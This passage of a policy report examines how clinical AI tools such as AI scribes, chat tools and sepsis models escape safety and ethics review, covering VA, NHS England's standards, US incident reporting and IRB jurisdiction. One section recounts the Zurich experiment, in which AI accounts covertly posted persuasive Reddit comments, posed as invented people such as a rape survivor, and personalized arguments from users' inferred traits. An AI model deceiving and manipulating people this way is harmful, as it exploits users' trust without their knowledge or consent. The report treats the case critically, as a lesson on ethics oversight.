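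The same two AI teams will chair the group that writes the guidance. That group reports to VHA's IT committee, and so does the subcommittee on which the patient safety center now has a seat. Patient safety staff therefore have a say, but still within an IT structure. The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. Some penalties are probably necessary, but a clinician who fears one has a reason to leave the chat tool out of an incident report, and the tool's role in incidents is what VHA most needs to know.

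There have been few public signs of progress since June. VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open in July. John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed VHA's response, resigned that month. *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Payne is temporarily replacing him. Worthington has also left. McManus, now the AI team's acting lead, co-wrote a 2023 VA position paper that the inspectors cite on the need for "clear guidance and guardrails". VHA has announced no finished guidance, and the inspectors did not ask it to suspend clinical use in the meantime.

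### A comparison without outcomes

The VA case is close to a natural experiment. One health system had two kinds of tool that could write the same kind of note, but it applied safeguards to only one kind. This is good evidence that a tool's classification largely determines which checks it gets, regardless of what the tool does.

This comparison does not show that the checks made the scribe's notes safer, because neither VA nor its inspectors have published an error rate for either kind of tool. The tools also differ in ways that could matter more than the safeguards. The scribe's makers built it for clinical notes, while the quality of a chat tool's note depends on the prompt and on what the clinician remembered to paste in. Clinicians may even read the chat tools' drafts more carefully because they wrote the prompts themselves.

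The scribe and VA GPT were also at different stages. In late 2025 the scribe was a pilot in about ten medical centers, while VA GPT was already available to every employee, and a small pilot is much easier to monitor. That difference is shrinking as the scribe spreads. The Abridge employee expected the company's scribe to reach its 400,000th recorded visit at VA by late June 2026, and *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reports that the department wants a contract covering the whole organization.

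VA could get a direct answer at modest cost. With patients' consent, it could run a few hundred recorded visits through both the scribe and VA GPT, using the most popular shared prompts for VA GPT. Clinicians who don't know which tool wrote which note could then count the errors.

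## What clinical safety bodies notice

VA's patient safety staff were barely involved in introducing its chat tools. When a clinical safety body does take part, it uses a method that engineers developed for chemical plants and aircraft. Staff list hazards and controls in the hazard log and judge how severe and how likely each harm would be. Once the system is in use, they collect reports of what went wrong and look for the causes.

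This method covers risks that arise without a malfunction. People using it can ask "What if the note describes an examination that nobody did?" as well as "What if the server goes down?" In principle, it suits behavioral risk much better than a security review does.

### A hazard log for the scribe

English health organizations commonly grade severity from minor to catastrophic and likelihood from very low to very high. A matrix turns each pair of grades into a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are generally acceptable. A 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and anything higher needs more work before launch. The short log below for the AI scribe uses invented ratings.

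| Hazard | Possible harm | Score before controls | Control | Score after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note describes a chest examination that never happened | The next doctor skips the examination and misses pneumonia | 3 (considerable, medium) | The scribe leaves findings blank unless the doctor dictates them | 2 (considerable, low) |
| The note names the wrong drug | The patient takes a dangerous drug | 3 (major, medium) | Prescriptions come from the prescribing system, never from the note | 2 (major, very low) |
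| The note leaves out an allergy | A later prescription causes a severe reaction | 3 (major, medium) | A nurse asks about allergies and records them separately | 3 (major, low) |
| The scribe makes more errors with some accents | Any of the above, mostly in one group of patients | Unknown | Test on recorded visits with those accents | Unknown until the test |

These controls limit what the model may write or stop anyone from relying on what it wrote, but they don't make the model more accurate in general. The allergy hazard still scores 3, so the clinical safety officer has to decide whether to accept it, and record the reason.

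The scores look more exact than they are. A team that hasn't counted errors has little basis for choosing between "low" and "medium", and for the chest examination that choice decides whether the score is 2 or 3. Safehand, a firm that trains clinical safety staff, reports in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that people interpret the column headings "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. If one hospital counts the doctor's reading of the draft as an existing control and another doesn't, they can give the same scribe different initial scores.

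Suppose the hospital launches the scribe, and a few months later a doctor reports a false chest examination in a colleague's note. An investigator then looks for causes. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI by whether they come from the system, the clinician or the way an institution deploys the system. All three could apply here. The scribe added the line, the doctor signed the note without reading it, and the clinic had shortened its appointments because it expected the scribe to save time. The officer might raise the likelihood back to "medium" and ask for longer appointments.

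Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that when departments buy AI separately, nobody sees the risks across the whole organization, so safety oversight misses some of them. This is close to the claim that treating AI as an IT purchase hides risks, although they argue the point in a white paper without measuring it.

### The English standards

In 2009, England introduced its two standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy their products. Each side assesses the risks itself. The duplication is deliberate, since a scribe company can't know that a particular clinic relies on temporary doctors who have never used its product.

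On April 27, 2025, NHS England applied the standards to AI scribes. It asked organizations to assign a clinical safety officer, identify the key risks and complete the DCB0160 documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). It also treated many scribes as medical devices. Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, explains that this follows the position of the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which considers a scribe a device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose.

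Under the current version of the guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends partly on how easily a user can check its output. A product that only produces a transcript is probably not a device, because a doctor can verify the words. NHS England considers a product likely to be a device if it uses generative AI to summarize the transcript. This distinction is sensible because an omission is much harder to notice in a summary. It is also based on what the product does, whereas under VA's labels, two tools that could write the same note had different safeguards.

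Two months later, in June 2025, NHS England issued a warning. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners in part of England, NHS England told providers not to use scribes that fail NHS standards and said that any scribe that summarizes consultations needs at least Class 1 device status. Liability for using a non-compliant product falls on the organization or the individual clinician. The warning suggests that some providers were not following the guidance.

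Class 1 is the lowest device class, and makers of Class 1 devices generally declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. NHS England has since set up a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves there too. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any supplier, so an English hospital that relies on the registry is still relying largely on vendor attestations, much as Ontario's doctors did. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a stricter process for some systems that the organization assures centrally, in which its own clinical safety group reviews the maker's safety case and hazard log before authorizing release.

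The guidance does give hospitals more responsibility than Ontario gave its doctors. Hospitals should ask suppliers how often clinicians found errors and omissions, and should judge a product's medical device status for themselves. They should also collect their own monitoring data and analyze it independently of the manufacturer. A pilot can last four months at most, and everyone involved must still meet the standards.

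An English hospital that did all this would be a counterexample to premise 4, that no other body catches what purchasing and IT reviews leave out. Its safety officer would have to consider the risk of invented findings even if the purchasing office had never heard of it. It is less clear how many hospitals do all this. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025, with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Participants consistently found the means of ensuring compliance insufficient and wanted better tracking and clearer consequences. They also named AI governance and monitoring after launch among the gaps.

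The law has become stricter, but the clinical safety standards haven't been updated to match. Since July 2025, the duty under Parliament's rules for new information standards has been "must comply" instead of "have regard to", and since February 2026 it can extend to IT suppliers. The 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 still carry the weaker duty, but NHS England expects future versions to use the new powers. NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, partly because of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). The consultation closed on September 11, 2026 (NHS Digital, *Clinical Risk Management*).

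### Voluntary checks in the United States

American hospitals have patient safety offices, but no national rule requires a safety case for an AI scribe. The guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued in September 2025 is voluntary, as is the certification that the Joint Commission introduced in 2026. *The CEO's Guide to AI Governance in Healthcare*, from the health technology association HIMSS, describes the certification as covering an organization's governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education. The certification does not cover AI products themselves, so a certified hospital could still have a poor scribe, though it should discover the problem sooner.

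HIMSS wants AI problems reported through a hospital's ordinary patient safety and quality channels, rather than in "an innovation tracker that executives never see". This is good advice, because a safety office already knows how to investigate a wrong dose. It also has a way to report to the board, which most AI project teams lack.

The federal SAFER Guides, revised in 2025, are checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their own electronic health records. Medicare asks hospitals to attest each year only that they have completed the assessment, so a hospital could find a serious weakness, leave it unfixed and still attest truthfully.

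Medicare has begun to offer a small incentive for reporting AI safety events. Its 2026 quality program for clinicians includes an optional activity, reproduced in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, in which a practice adds a field for AI-attributable events to its safety reports. The definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. It includes even a simple drug alert, but a practice could argue that it excludes an AI scribe because a scribe only takes notes.

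According to HIT Consultant, ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organization, also opened a national channel for AI reports in August 2026. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and follow up with the hospital that sent it. If a design flaw could affect other hospitals, ECRI issues a hazard alert. Three odd notes from one hospital might mean little, but would suggest a problem with the product if thirty hospitals reported the same ones.

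### What incident reports have found

Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) says it has identified very few reports in which AI caused or contributed to an event, though it doesn't give a count. The agency runs the state's database of patient safety events, which should be a good place to look for AI-related harm because hospitals must report events that injured nobody as well as those that did. They filed more than 300,000 reports in 2024. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched the database for events that involved AI, but worked from a limited sample.

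In most of the sampled reports, AI had helped, either by spotting findings on scans that a person had missed or by warning staff that a patient was about to get out of bed. In the few where AI did harm, it had misread an image, or a new monitoring program had produced so many notifications that staff were slow to identify an urgent finding. The delay is a deployment problem as much as a model problem, since every notification could have been correct.

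Reports probably favor AI because its successes are easier to see than its failures, though the favorable balance may also be real. When software flags a fracture that the radiologist missed, everyone involved knows that AI found it, but when a scribe drops an allergy, nothing in the note shows the omission. Rebecca Jones, who directs data science at the agency, says in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that it also isn't clear whether ignoring a poor recommendation from an AI tool is a reportable event. Clinicians may regard it as a normal part of working with AI, she says.

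Reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, contain more about causes, though the most detailed analysis is now old. It covers 266 events from 2015 to 2021 involving devices that use machine learning. As Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recount, 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. The analysts gave each event one main cause:

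| Main cause | Share of events | Events that harmed a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Data going into the device, such as a faulty image | 82% | 33 of 248, together with the next row |
| The device's own processing or software | 11% | (counted above) |
| The way people used it | 7% | 10 of 18 |

Problems with how people used the products were rare in these reports but caused harm much more often than other problems. I would not apply the percentages to scribes, because one mammography product accounted for 184 of the 266 events and moving machinery caused some of the injuries.

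 Hospitals and other facilities also filed only 11 of the reports, while manufacturers filed 241.

Newer work has not resolved the uncertainty. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, but they involved only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those examined. The other devices either rarely failed or had failures that nobody reported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which examined reports on about 950 devices, concludes that the FDA's system is insufficient for assessing their safety. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that such reports rarely separate problems with the AI from those with the hardware, the data transfer or the user. The reports also don't include how many times the devices were used, so we can't tell whether 30 injuries is a high or low rate.

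No one yet knows what share of patient safety events AI causes. Many AI scribes would be missing from the FDA's figures anyway, because it is unclear whether US law treats them as devices.

### How much doctors leave unreported

Better evidence on scribes comes from a US hospital system. For *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected the comments that doctors there typed into their scribe app about particular notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits. They left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 visits, and 415 of the doctors left none.

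After removing 77 comments unrelated to safety, the researchers used software to group the rest by topic and checked the groups by hand. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medications, including misspelled names and wrong doses. Others described missing discussions of surgery, statements attributed to the wrong person and conditions the patient didn't have. The most active commenter wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and a group of 67 about sleep medicine seems to have come mainly from one specialist. A safety office that ranked problems by number of complaints would have put sleep medicine near the top because that doctor commented so often.

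The comments show that errors occurred in real visits, and Dai and colleagues claim no more than that. The other 415 doctors left no comments, but this doesn't show that their notes were good, since many doctors correct a mistake without reporting it. If 5% of the drafts had contained an error worth reporting, about 2,500 drafts would have had one, but the doctors commented on fewer than 400.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe invent information, including drug allergies and blood pressures. A fifth of those said it happened frequently. The survey is imperfect, because people who had trouble may be more likely to reply, and someone who remembers one error counts the same as someone who saw fifty. Still, 47% is hard to reconcile with a handful of incident reports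 unless most errors go unreported.

Underreporting of safety events predates AI. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the adverse events found in medical records never reach the official reports. AI adds to the problem because staff also have to realize that AI was involved, and VA's empty search results are the extreme case.

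### Harm without an incident

Better reporting would not be enough, because some harms never look like an incident to anyone. The simplest case is a small error spread over many patients. Suppose 500 doctors at a hospital each sign 3,000 scribe notes a year, and one note in 1,000 gives the wrong duration for a symptom. The hospital would have 1,500 wrong notes a year, but each doctor would sign only three, months apart, and would reasonably take them for slips. Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI evaluation at Duke Health, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that AI can repeat the same error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it.

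Unequal performance can be invisible for the same reason. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a well-known older algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed, and systematically underestimated illness among Black patients. No nurse could have reported this, because a patient ranked too low didn't get extra help, and nothing visibly went wrong. Finding the pattern took a comparison across thousands of patients. They also cite a prediction model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose warnings became less reliable over time, which would have felt to the doctor receiving them like one more false alarm.

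Billing and scheduling tools often fall outside the remit of clinical safety bodies. If the scribe suggests a more expensive billing code than the visit justifies, the patient's health is unaffected, so the error doesn't fit in the hazard log. But a scheduling model that gives later appointments to patients who are predicted to miss them could delay a diagnosis. A safety officer could log that hazard, but only if somebody thinks to show the officer a scheduling product. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises hospitals to include claims processing and other non-clinical AI in their governance, and to make sure these tools are valuable to the organization.

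Hazard logs also record only what might go wrong, which can make a useful tool look worse than it is. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an AI system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final record. A safety body that saw only the harmful recommendations might have shut the system down, but in 118 visits the system fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system.

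### Audits and labels

A safety body can review a sample of notes without waiting for reports. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. That share is about five times the share of visits that drew a comment in the study by Dai and colleagues. The physicians all answered the same questions. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

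An audit can also find unequal performance if someone designs it to. In the earlier example, the scribe made serious errors in 6% of notes for the fifth of patients with less familiar accents, and in 1% of notes for everyone else. A random sample of 400 notes would include about 80 from the smaller group, with perhaps five errors, against three among the other 320. That difference is suggestive but easy to dismiss. If the hospital draws 200 notes from each group, it should find about 12 errors in the smaller group and two in the larger, while still reading 400 notes.

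It matters a great deal who reads the notes. In the pilot, the physicians judged notes from their own scribe, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on doctors auditing themselves. Doctors are not very good at this. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at MedStar Health, told the Duke event that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message. An auditor with the recording and no stake in the note would presumably do better but cost more.

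Labels can help staff identify when AI contributed to a safety problem. Duke is adding a flag to its safety reports so that staff can say whether an algorithm was involved, and reviewers who understand AI help investigate. MedStar has a similar mechanism, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. He also wants recurring tests of each tool. A label on the clinical note would help more than a flag on the safety report, but VA's AI-drafted notes don't have one.

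Both repairs depend on records of the visit. Without the recording or the transcript, an auditor can't tell that a doctor never listened to the patient's chest, but privacy staff have good reasons to delete recordings quickly. NHS England tells hospitals to ask how long a product keeps its audio, transcripts and final notes for audit. If it keeps audio for seven days, the safety body has to draw its sample of recordings within that week.

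## When research ethics boards have jurisdiction over AI

A clinical safety officer can examine any product that might hurt a patient, but an institutional review board (IRB) has authority only over research. Whether an IRB reviews an AI system therefore depends largely on why the hospital is using it. Most cases can be decided using two definitions in federal law.

### The definitions of "research" and "human subject"

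The Common Rule, the research regulations that many US federal agencies share, defines research in section 46.102(l), as published on eCFR. The definition covers any systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, including "research development, testing, and evaluation." Knowledge is generalizable, roughly, if it is meant to hold beyond the place that produced it. The definition doesn't mention risk, so it can include a harmless survey and exclude a dangerous change to patient care.

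Under section 46.102(e), a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research does either of the following:

- obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyzes them
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens

Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes. Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily tell whose it is. An investigator who studies a named patient's medical record is therefore studying a human subject, even if the two never meet.

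Research on human subjects can still be exempt. Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts some reuse of existing records, for instance when the investigator records nothing that identifies the patients and does not contact or re-identify them. It also exempts the analysis of identifiable health information when the federal health privacy rules govern that use. The Common Rule applies only to research that a participating agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a startup that uses its investors' money to train a model on purchased records may fall outside it.

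### Quality improvement

Most quality improvement is not research, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. For example, hospitals that adopt a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then check patients' charts to see whether errors fell need neither an IRB's approval nor the patients' consent. But a project can be both quality improvement and research. If a hospital introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence on how well it works, the research rules may apply. The guidance isn't binding and predates the current version of the Common Rule, though HHS says the guidance still reflects its general thinking.

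Whether a project counts as research depends on whether it was designed to learn something general. HHS says that planning to publish an account of a project doesn't make it research, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish.

This is awkward for AI because a hospital that introduces an untested tool only to improve its own care seems to fall outside the rules. The same hospital may fall under them, and so face more scrutiny, if it also sets out to learn whether the tool works in general.

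### The FDA's different test

The FDA has its own rules for studies of the products it regulates. Title 21, Part 56 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires IRB review of a "clinical investigation", which is an experiment involving a regulated product and at least one human subject. The study must also either require prior submission to the FDA or be intended to produce results that support an application to the agency. A human subject is anyone who participates, either by receiving the product or as a control, whether or not they can be identified.

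eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, which covers device studies, includes people "on whose specimen" somebody uses the device. A laboratory that tries a new device on leftover blood samples therefore has human subjects even if it has removed every name. Maisel (2021), in *Studies Using Leftover, Deidentified Human Specimens Require IRB Review*, reminded manufacturers of this on the FDA's behalf.

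The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, applies the same reasoning to data. Its guidance, *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order has federal agencies using that term. The guidance says that FDA regulations treat the data itself as a human subject, so a study may need IRB review even while its model is still being trained on records without names. IRB guidance at Northwestern University and slides from SUNY Downstate take a similar position. This is an interpretation, because the regulation's definition mentions specimens but not data. Institutions that follow it will review more AI studies.

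This applies only if the software is a medical device. NIH notes that the law excludes software for billing and scheduling, electronic patient records, and some decision-support software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) says a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would also likely fall outside FDA oversight. It is less clear whether an AI scribe that summarizes would.

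### One model in four versions

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthy people tend to have few laboratory tests, so the model learned to treat a short test history as a sign of low risk. As a result, it wrongly gives low scores to sick patients who had rarely seen a doctor. The table applies the Common Rule to four uses of this model, assuming the rule covers the hospital's research.

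| What the hospital does | Research? | Human subjects? | IRB review? | Who the flaw can harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on old records without names | Yes, if the model is for future patients | No | No | Nobody yet |
| Runs it silently beside care to validate it for other hospitals | Yes | Yes, because each score belongs to a known patient | Possibly, unless an exemption applies | Nobody directly, because the staff treating patients don't see the scores |
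| Switches it on in all 20 wards to improve care | No | The question doesn't arise | No | Patients in 20 wards |
| Switches it on in 10 of the 20 wards to learn whether such models save lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Patients in 10 wards |

The first row depends on a judgment that lawyers could dispute. Some people argue that training or validating an algorithm is not research. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the health secretary's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP), accepts that argument only for an algorithm that will never leave its original dataset. It says that building a tool for a wider community, or for data nobody has collected yet, is like developing a diagnostic test and should get the same oversight. Even when the work is research, the Common Rule requires no IRB review if the team can't readily tell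 whose records it has, because there are then no human subjects.

Whether the silent run needs review also depends on its purpose. If the hospital only wants to know whether the model suits its own wards, the run is probably quality improvement rather than research. The comparison between wards is the clearest case for review, because the researchers change patients' surroundings to learn something general.

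So the flaw gets an ethics review when it can reach patients in 10 wards, but not in the routine rollout, where it can reach patients in 20. A board might not find the flaw, but federal law doesn't require anyone to ask for a review of the rollout.

If the model is a device and its maker wants the results for an FDA application, the training, the silent run and the ward comparison could all need IRB review, even if the data contain no names. The routine rollout probably still would not, because ordinary care isn't an experiment. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) says that collecting data on a legally marketed device in the normal course of medical practice likely needs no investigational exemption, which is permission to study a device before approval. The exemption is a separate requirement from IRB review, but both depend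 on whether the study changes patients' care.

A hospital that buys an AI scribe is normally doing a routine rollout. The vendor may have had an IRB review an earlier trial, but that review did not cover the hospital's patients.

### What an IRB asks

In the ward comparison, a purchasing office would want to know what the sepsis model costs and who pays if it fails. An IRB has to decide whether the researchers have minimized the risks to patients, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Its members would ask what happens to a patient with a falsely low score. The error may do little damage if nurses keep up their usual checks, but it could kill a patient if the hospital reduces those checks for people with low scores.

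In guidance issued in August 2025, the University of Washington tells its IRB to consider misleading outputs, declining performance and over-reliance by clinicians. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy center, adds questions about who reviews the outputs before they affect care and what training the staff will get.

The board also decides whether patients must consent. It can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver, which might be true of a study comparing whole wards. Where consent is needed, the University of Washington wants the consent form to state what the AI does, whether it keeps learning during the study, and whether a person will review its outputs. The MRCT Center wants participants to understand that nobody can remove their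 data from a trained model.

Monitoring is the part of ethics review closest to what AI buyers lack. The Common Rule requires, when appropriate, a plan for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe. In practice, the plan may include a stopping rule, a result agreed in advance that halts the study. For the sepsis model, the rule might be to stop if the model misses more than three of the first 20 cases. A model that misses 10% of cases would trigger this rule by chance about 13% of the time, while one that misses 40% would trigger it about 98% of the time. The researchers can argue with the board about the threshold, but only before they know the results.

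Researchers must also get the board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. If the vendor of the sepsis model releases a new version in the fourth month, the wards can't install it without that approval. In an ordinary purchase, they often can. For example, the company behind Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, added generative AI after researchers had tested a scripted version.

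These protections end with the study. If the comparison goes well and the hospital extends the model to all 20 wards, the board no longer has authority over its use. Even during the study, the board may check on it infrequently, because the Common Rule no longer requires yearly review of most research eligible for expedited review.

### What an IRB is told to leave out

Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as research risks within its responsibility. In the ward comparison, the board can weigh the danger to patients in the 10 wards, but not the danger that 500 other hospitals will read the results, buy the model and miss sepsis in people who rarely see a doctor.

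The clause sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study of welfare payments because its members dislike the policy that the findings might support. But it also means that a board can count a study's value to future patients as a benefit without counting long-range harm to the same people as a risk. SACHRP objects to this asymmetry because the most important harms of AI research fall on groups. It expects most IRBs to read the clause as barring them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

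*AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, describes a 2017 study that claimed to recognize sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics feared that a repressive government could use such a tool. The study itself posed little risk to the people in the photographs, and an IRB that follows the clause can't consider the danger to anyone else.

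Boards may have more room to act than this suggests. *Institutional Review Board Approval* (Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady) notes that different IRBs might interpret the clause differently. In a reply included in Hurley's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a reader argues that boards can consider later effects when they judge how important the knowledge is. This argument is ingenious but strained, because it counts under "importance" the same effects that the rule's next sentences exclude from "risk". The clause also doesn't stop boards from considering bias within a study. Patients in the 10 wards are subjects, so the board can protect them if the sepsis model gives some of them falsely low scores.

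### A biased algorithm that needed no IRB approval

The older algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health shows what can happen when a tool goes straight into routine use. In the 2010s, US health systems and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The program automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

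The developers had the algorithm predict future medical costs because a patient's need for care is hard to measure. They left race out of the inputs, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients. A buyer who checked whether it predicted costs accurately, as specified, would have found that it did so about equally well for both groups.

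The score was a badly biased measure of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Researchers independent of the manufacturer found this because they had both the scores and the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients. They compared how sick Black and White patients were at each score, which is a simple analysis once someone has the data and thinks of the question. The manufacturer then confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

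The rules did not require an IRB to review the deployment because it wasn't research. The hospital was using the score to run a program, not to produce generalizable knowledge. The study that exposed the bias was research, so federal law regulated the investigation of the algorithm more than the hospital's use of it.

An IRB might well have missed the problem. A board might have asked whether the program selected patients fairly, and accepted the answer that race was not an input. Finding the bias required comparing patients' scores with how sick they were, and an IRB normally reviews a plan before such data exist. But the board could have made that comparison a condition of approval.

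### A board that could object but not stop a study

Even when a project is clearly research, a board needs the power to refuse it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For some, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

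A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ran the study without telling participants and broke the forum's rules. The university later said the committee's assessments were recommendations and not legally binding.

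The researchers argued that people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently, and that hostile governments could run the same experiment without publishing anything. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. But the committee had already heard their plan and still had reservations, which the researchers were not obliged to resolve before starting. After the public outcry in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning, the committee announced stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

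A US board with jurisdiction could have refused to approve the study. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioral experiments, but one that deceives participants about its purpose is exempt only if they agree in advance to be misled. The forum's moderators also said that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. In the US, the researchers would have needed approval before making that change, although a board can enforce this requirement only if it learns of the change.

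### Current guidance on AI research

Universities have begun to interpret the definitions more broadly. The University of Washington revised its reading of "human subject" in 2025, so its IRB now reviews some AI research on records without names. The university made this change because modern systems can re-identify people by combining datasets. SACHRP made a similar point in 2022, when it described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

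The university divides the development of an AI system into discovery, translation and deployment. In discovery, researchers build a model and explore data. In translation, they test its performance. The results may not affect a patient's care in either of these stages. In deployment, the model can affect care, so the full board is more likely to review the study. The IRB approves one stage at a time, and researchers must submit new answers before moving to the next. The silent sepsis model would be in translation, so the researchers should decide beforehand what to do if it flags a patient whom the nurses think is fine.

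The MRCT Center's framework uses the same stages. Both documents draw on a 2024 white paper by Tamiko Eto and colleagues. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) have since proposed matching the depth of review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Under that proposal, a routine rollout would deserve the closest review.

But "deployment" in these documents means deployment within a study. The first question in the MRCT Center's decision tree is whether the activity is research, which typically rules out local quality improvement. The University of Washington's guidance covers human subjects research led by its medical school, and NIH likewise addresses people who use AI in studies. A hospital could follow all three and still buy an AI scribe for 2,000 doctors without submitting it to an IRB.

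### Extending IRB review, supplementing it or leaving it alone

The case for extending IRB review to deployment predates current AI systems. Kass, Faden and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Research-Treatment Distinction* that the line between research and treatment overprotects patients in low-risk studies and underprotects patients who receive unproven care. This argument fits the sepsis model well, because a patient in the routine rollout faces the same false score as a patient in the ward comparison and is no safer because the hospital isn't doing research.

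Others would create a parallel review. *The Ethics of Using Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care* (Lynn, Baily and colleagues, 2007) recommended keeping most quality improvement away from IRBs and supervising it as part of clinical practice, in proportion to its risk. A quality improvement board could supervise AI in the same way, with members who know the wards and can follow a tool for years. It would need its own power to stop a tool, which the Zurich committee lacked.

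Stanford University created a separate body to review the harms that IRBs must leave out. Its Ethics and Society Review asks researchers to describe their project's risks to society and commit to reducing them. A faculty panel discusses the statement with them, and participating grant programs withhold funding until the process is complete. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and society review*, evaluated the review's first year with an AI grant program. All the researchers who responded were willing to use it again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and researchers' impressions don't establish that the review prevented any harm. The review is also tied to research grants, so it wouldn't cover a hospital buying an AI scribe.

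The remaining position is to keep the remit of IRBs narrow. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report an argument that IRBs may be the wrong body for some AI trials because of their limited scope and focus on individuals. SACHRP thinks many foreseeable harms extend beyond any single institution and would be better handled at the federal level, since leaving them to institutions would result in uneven protection.

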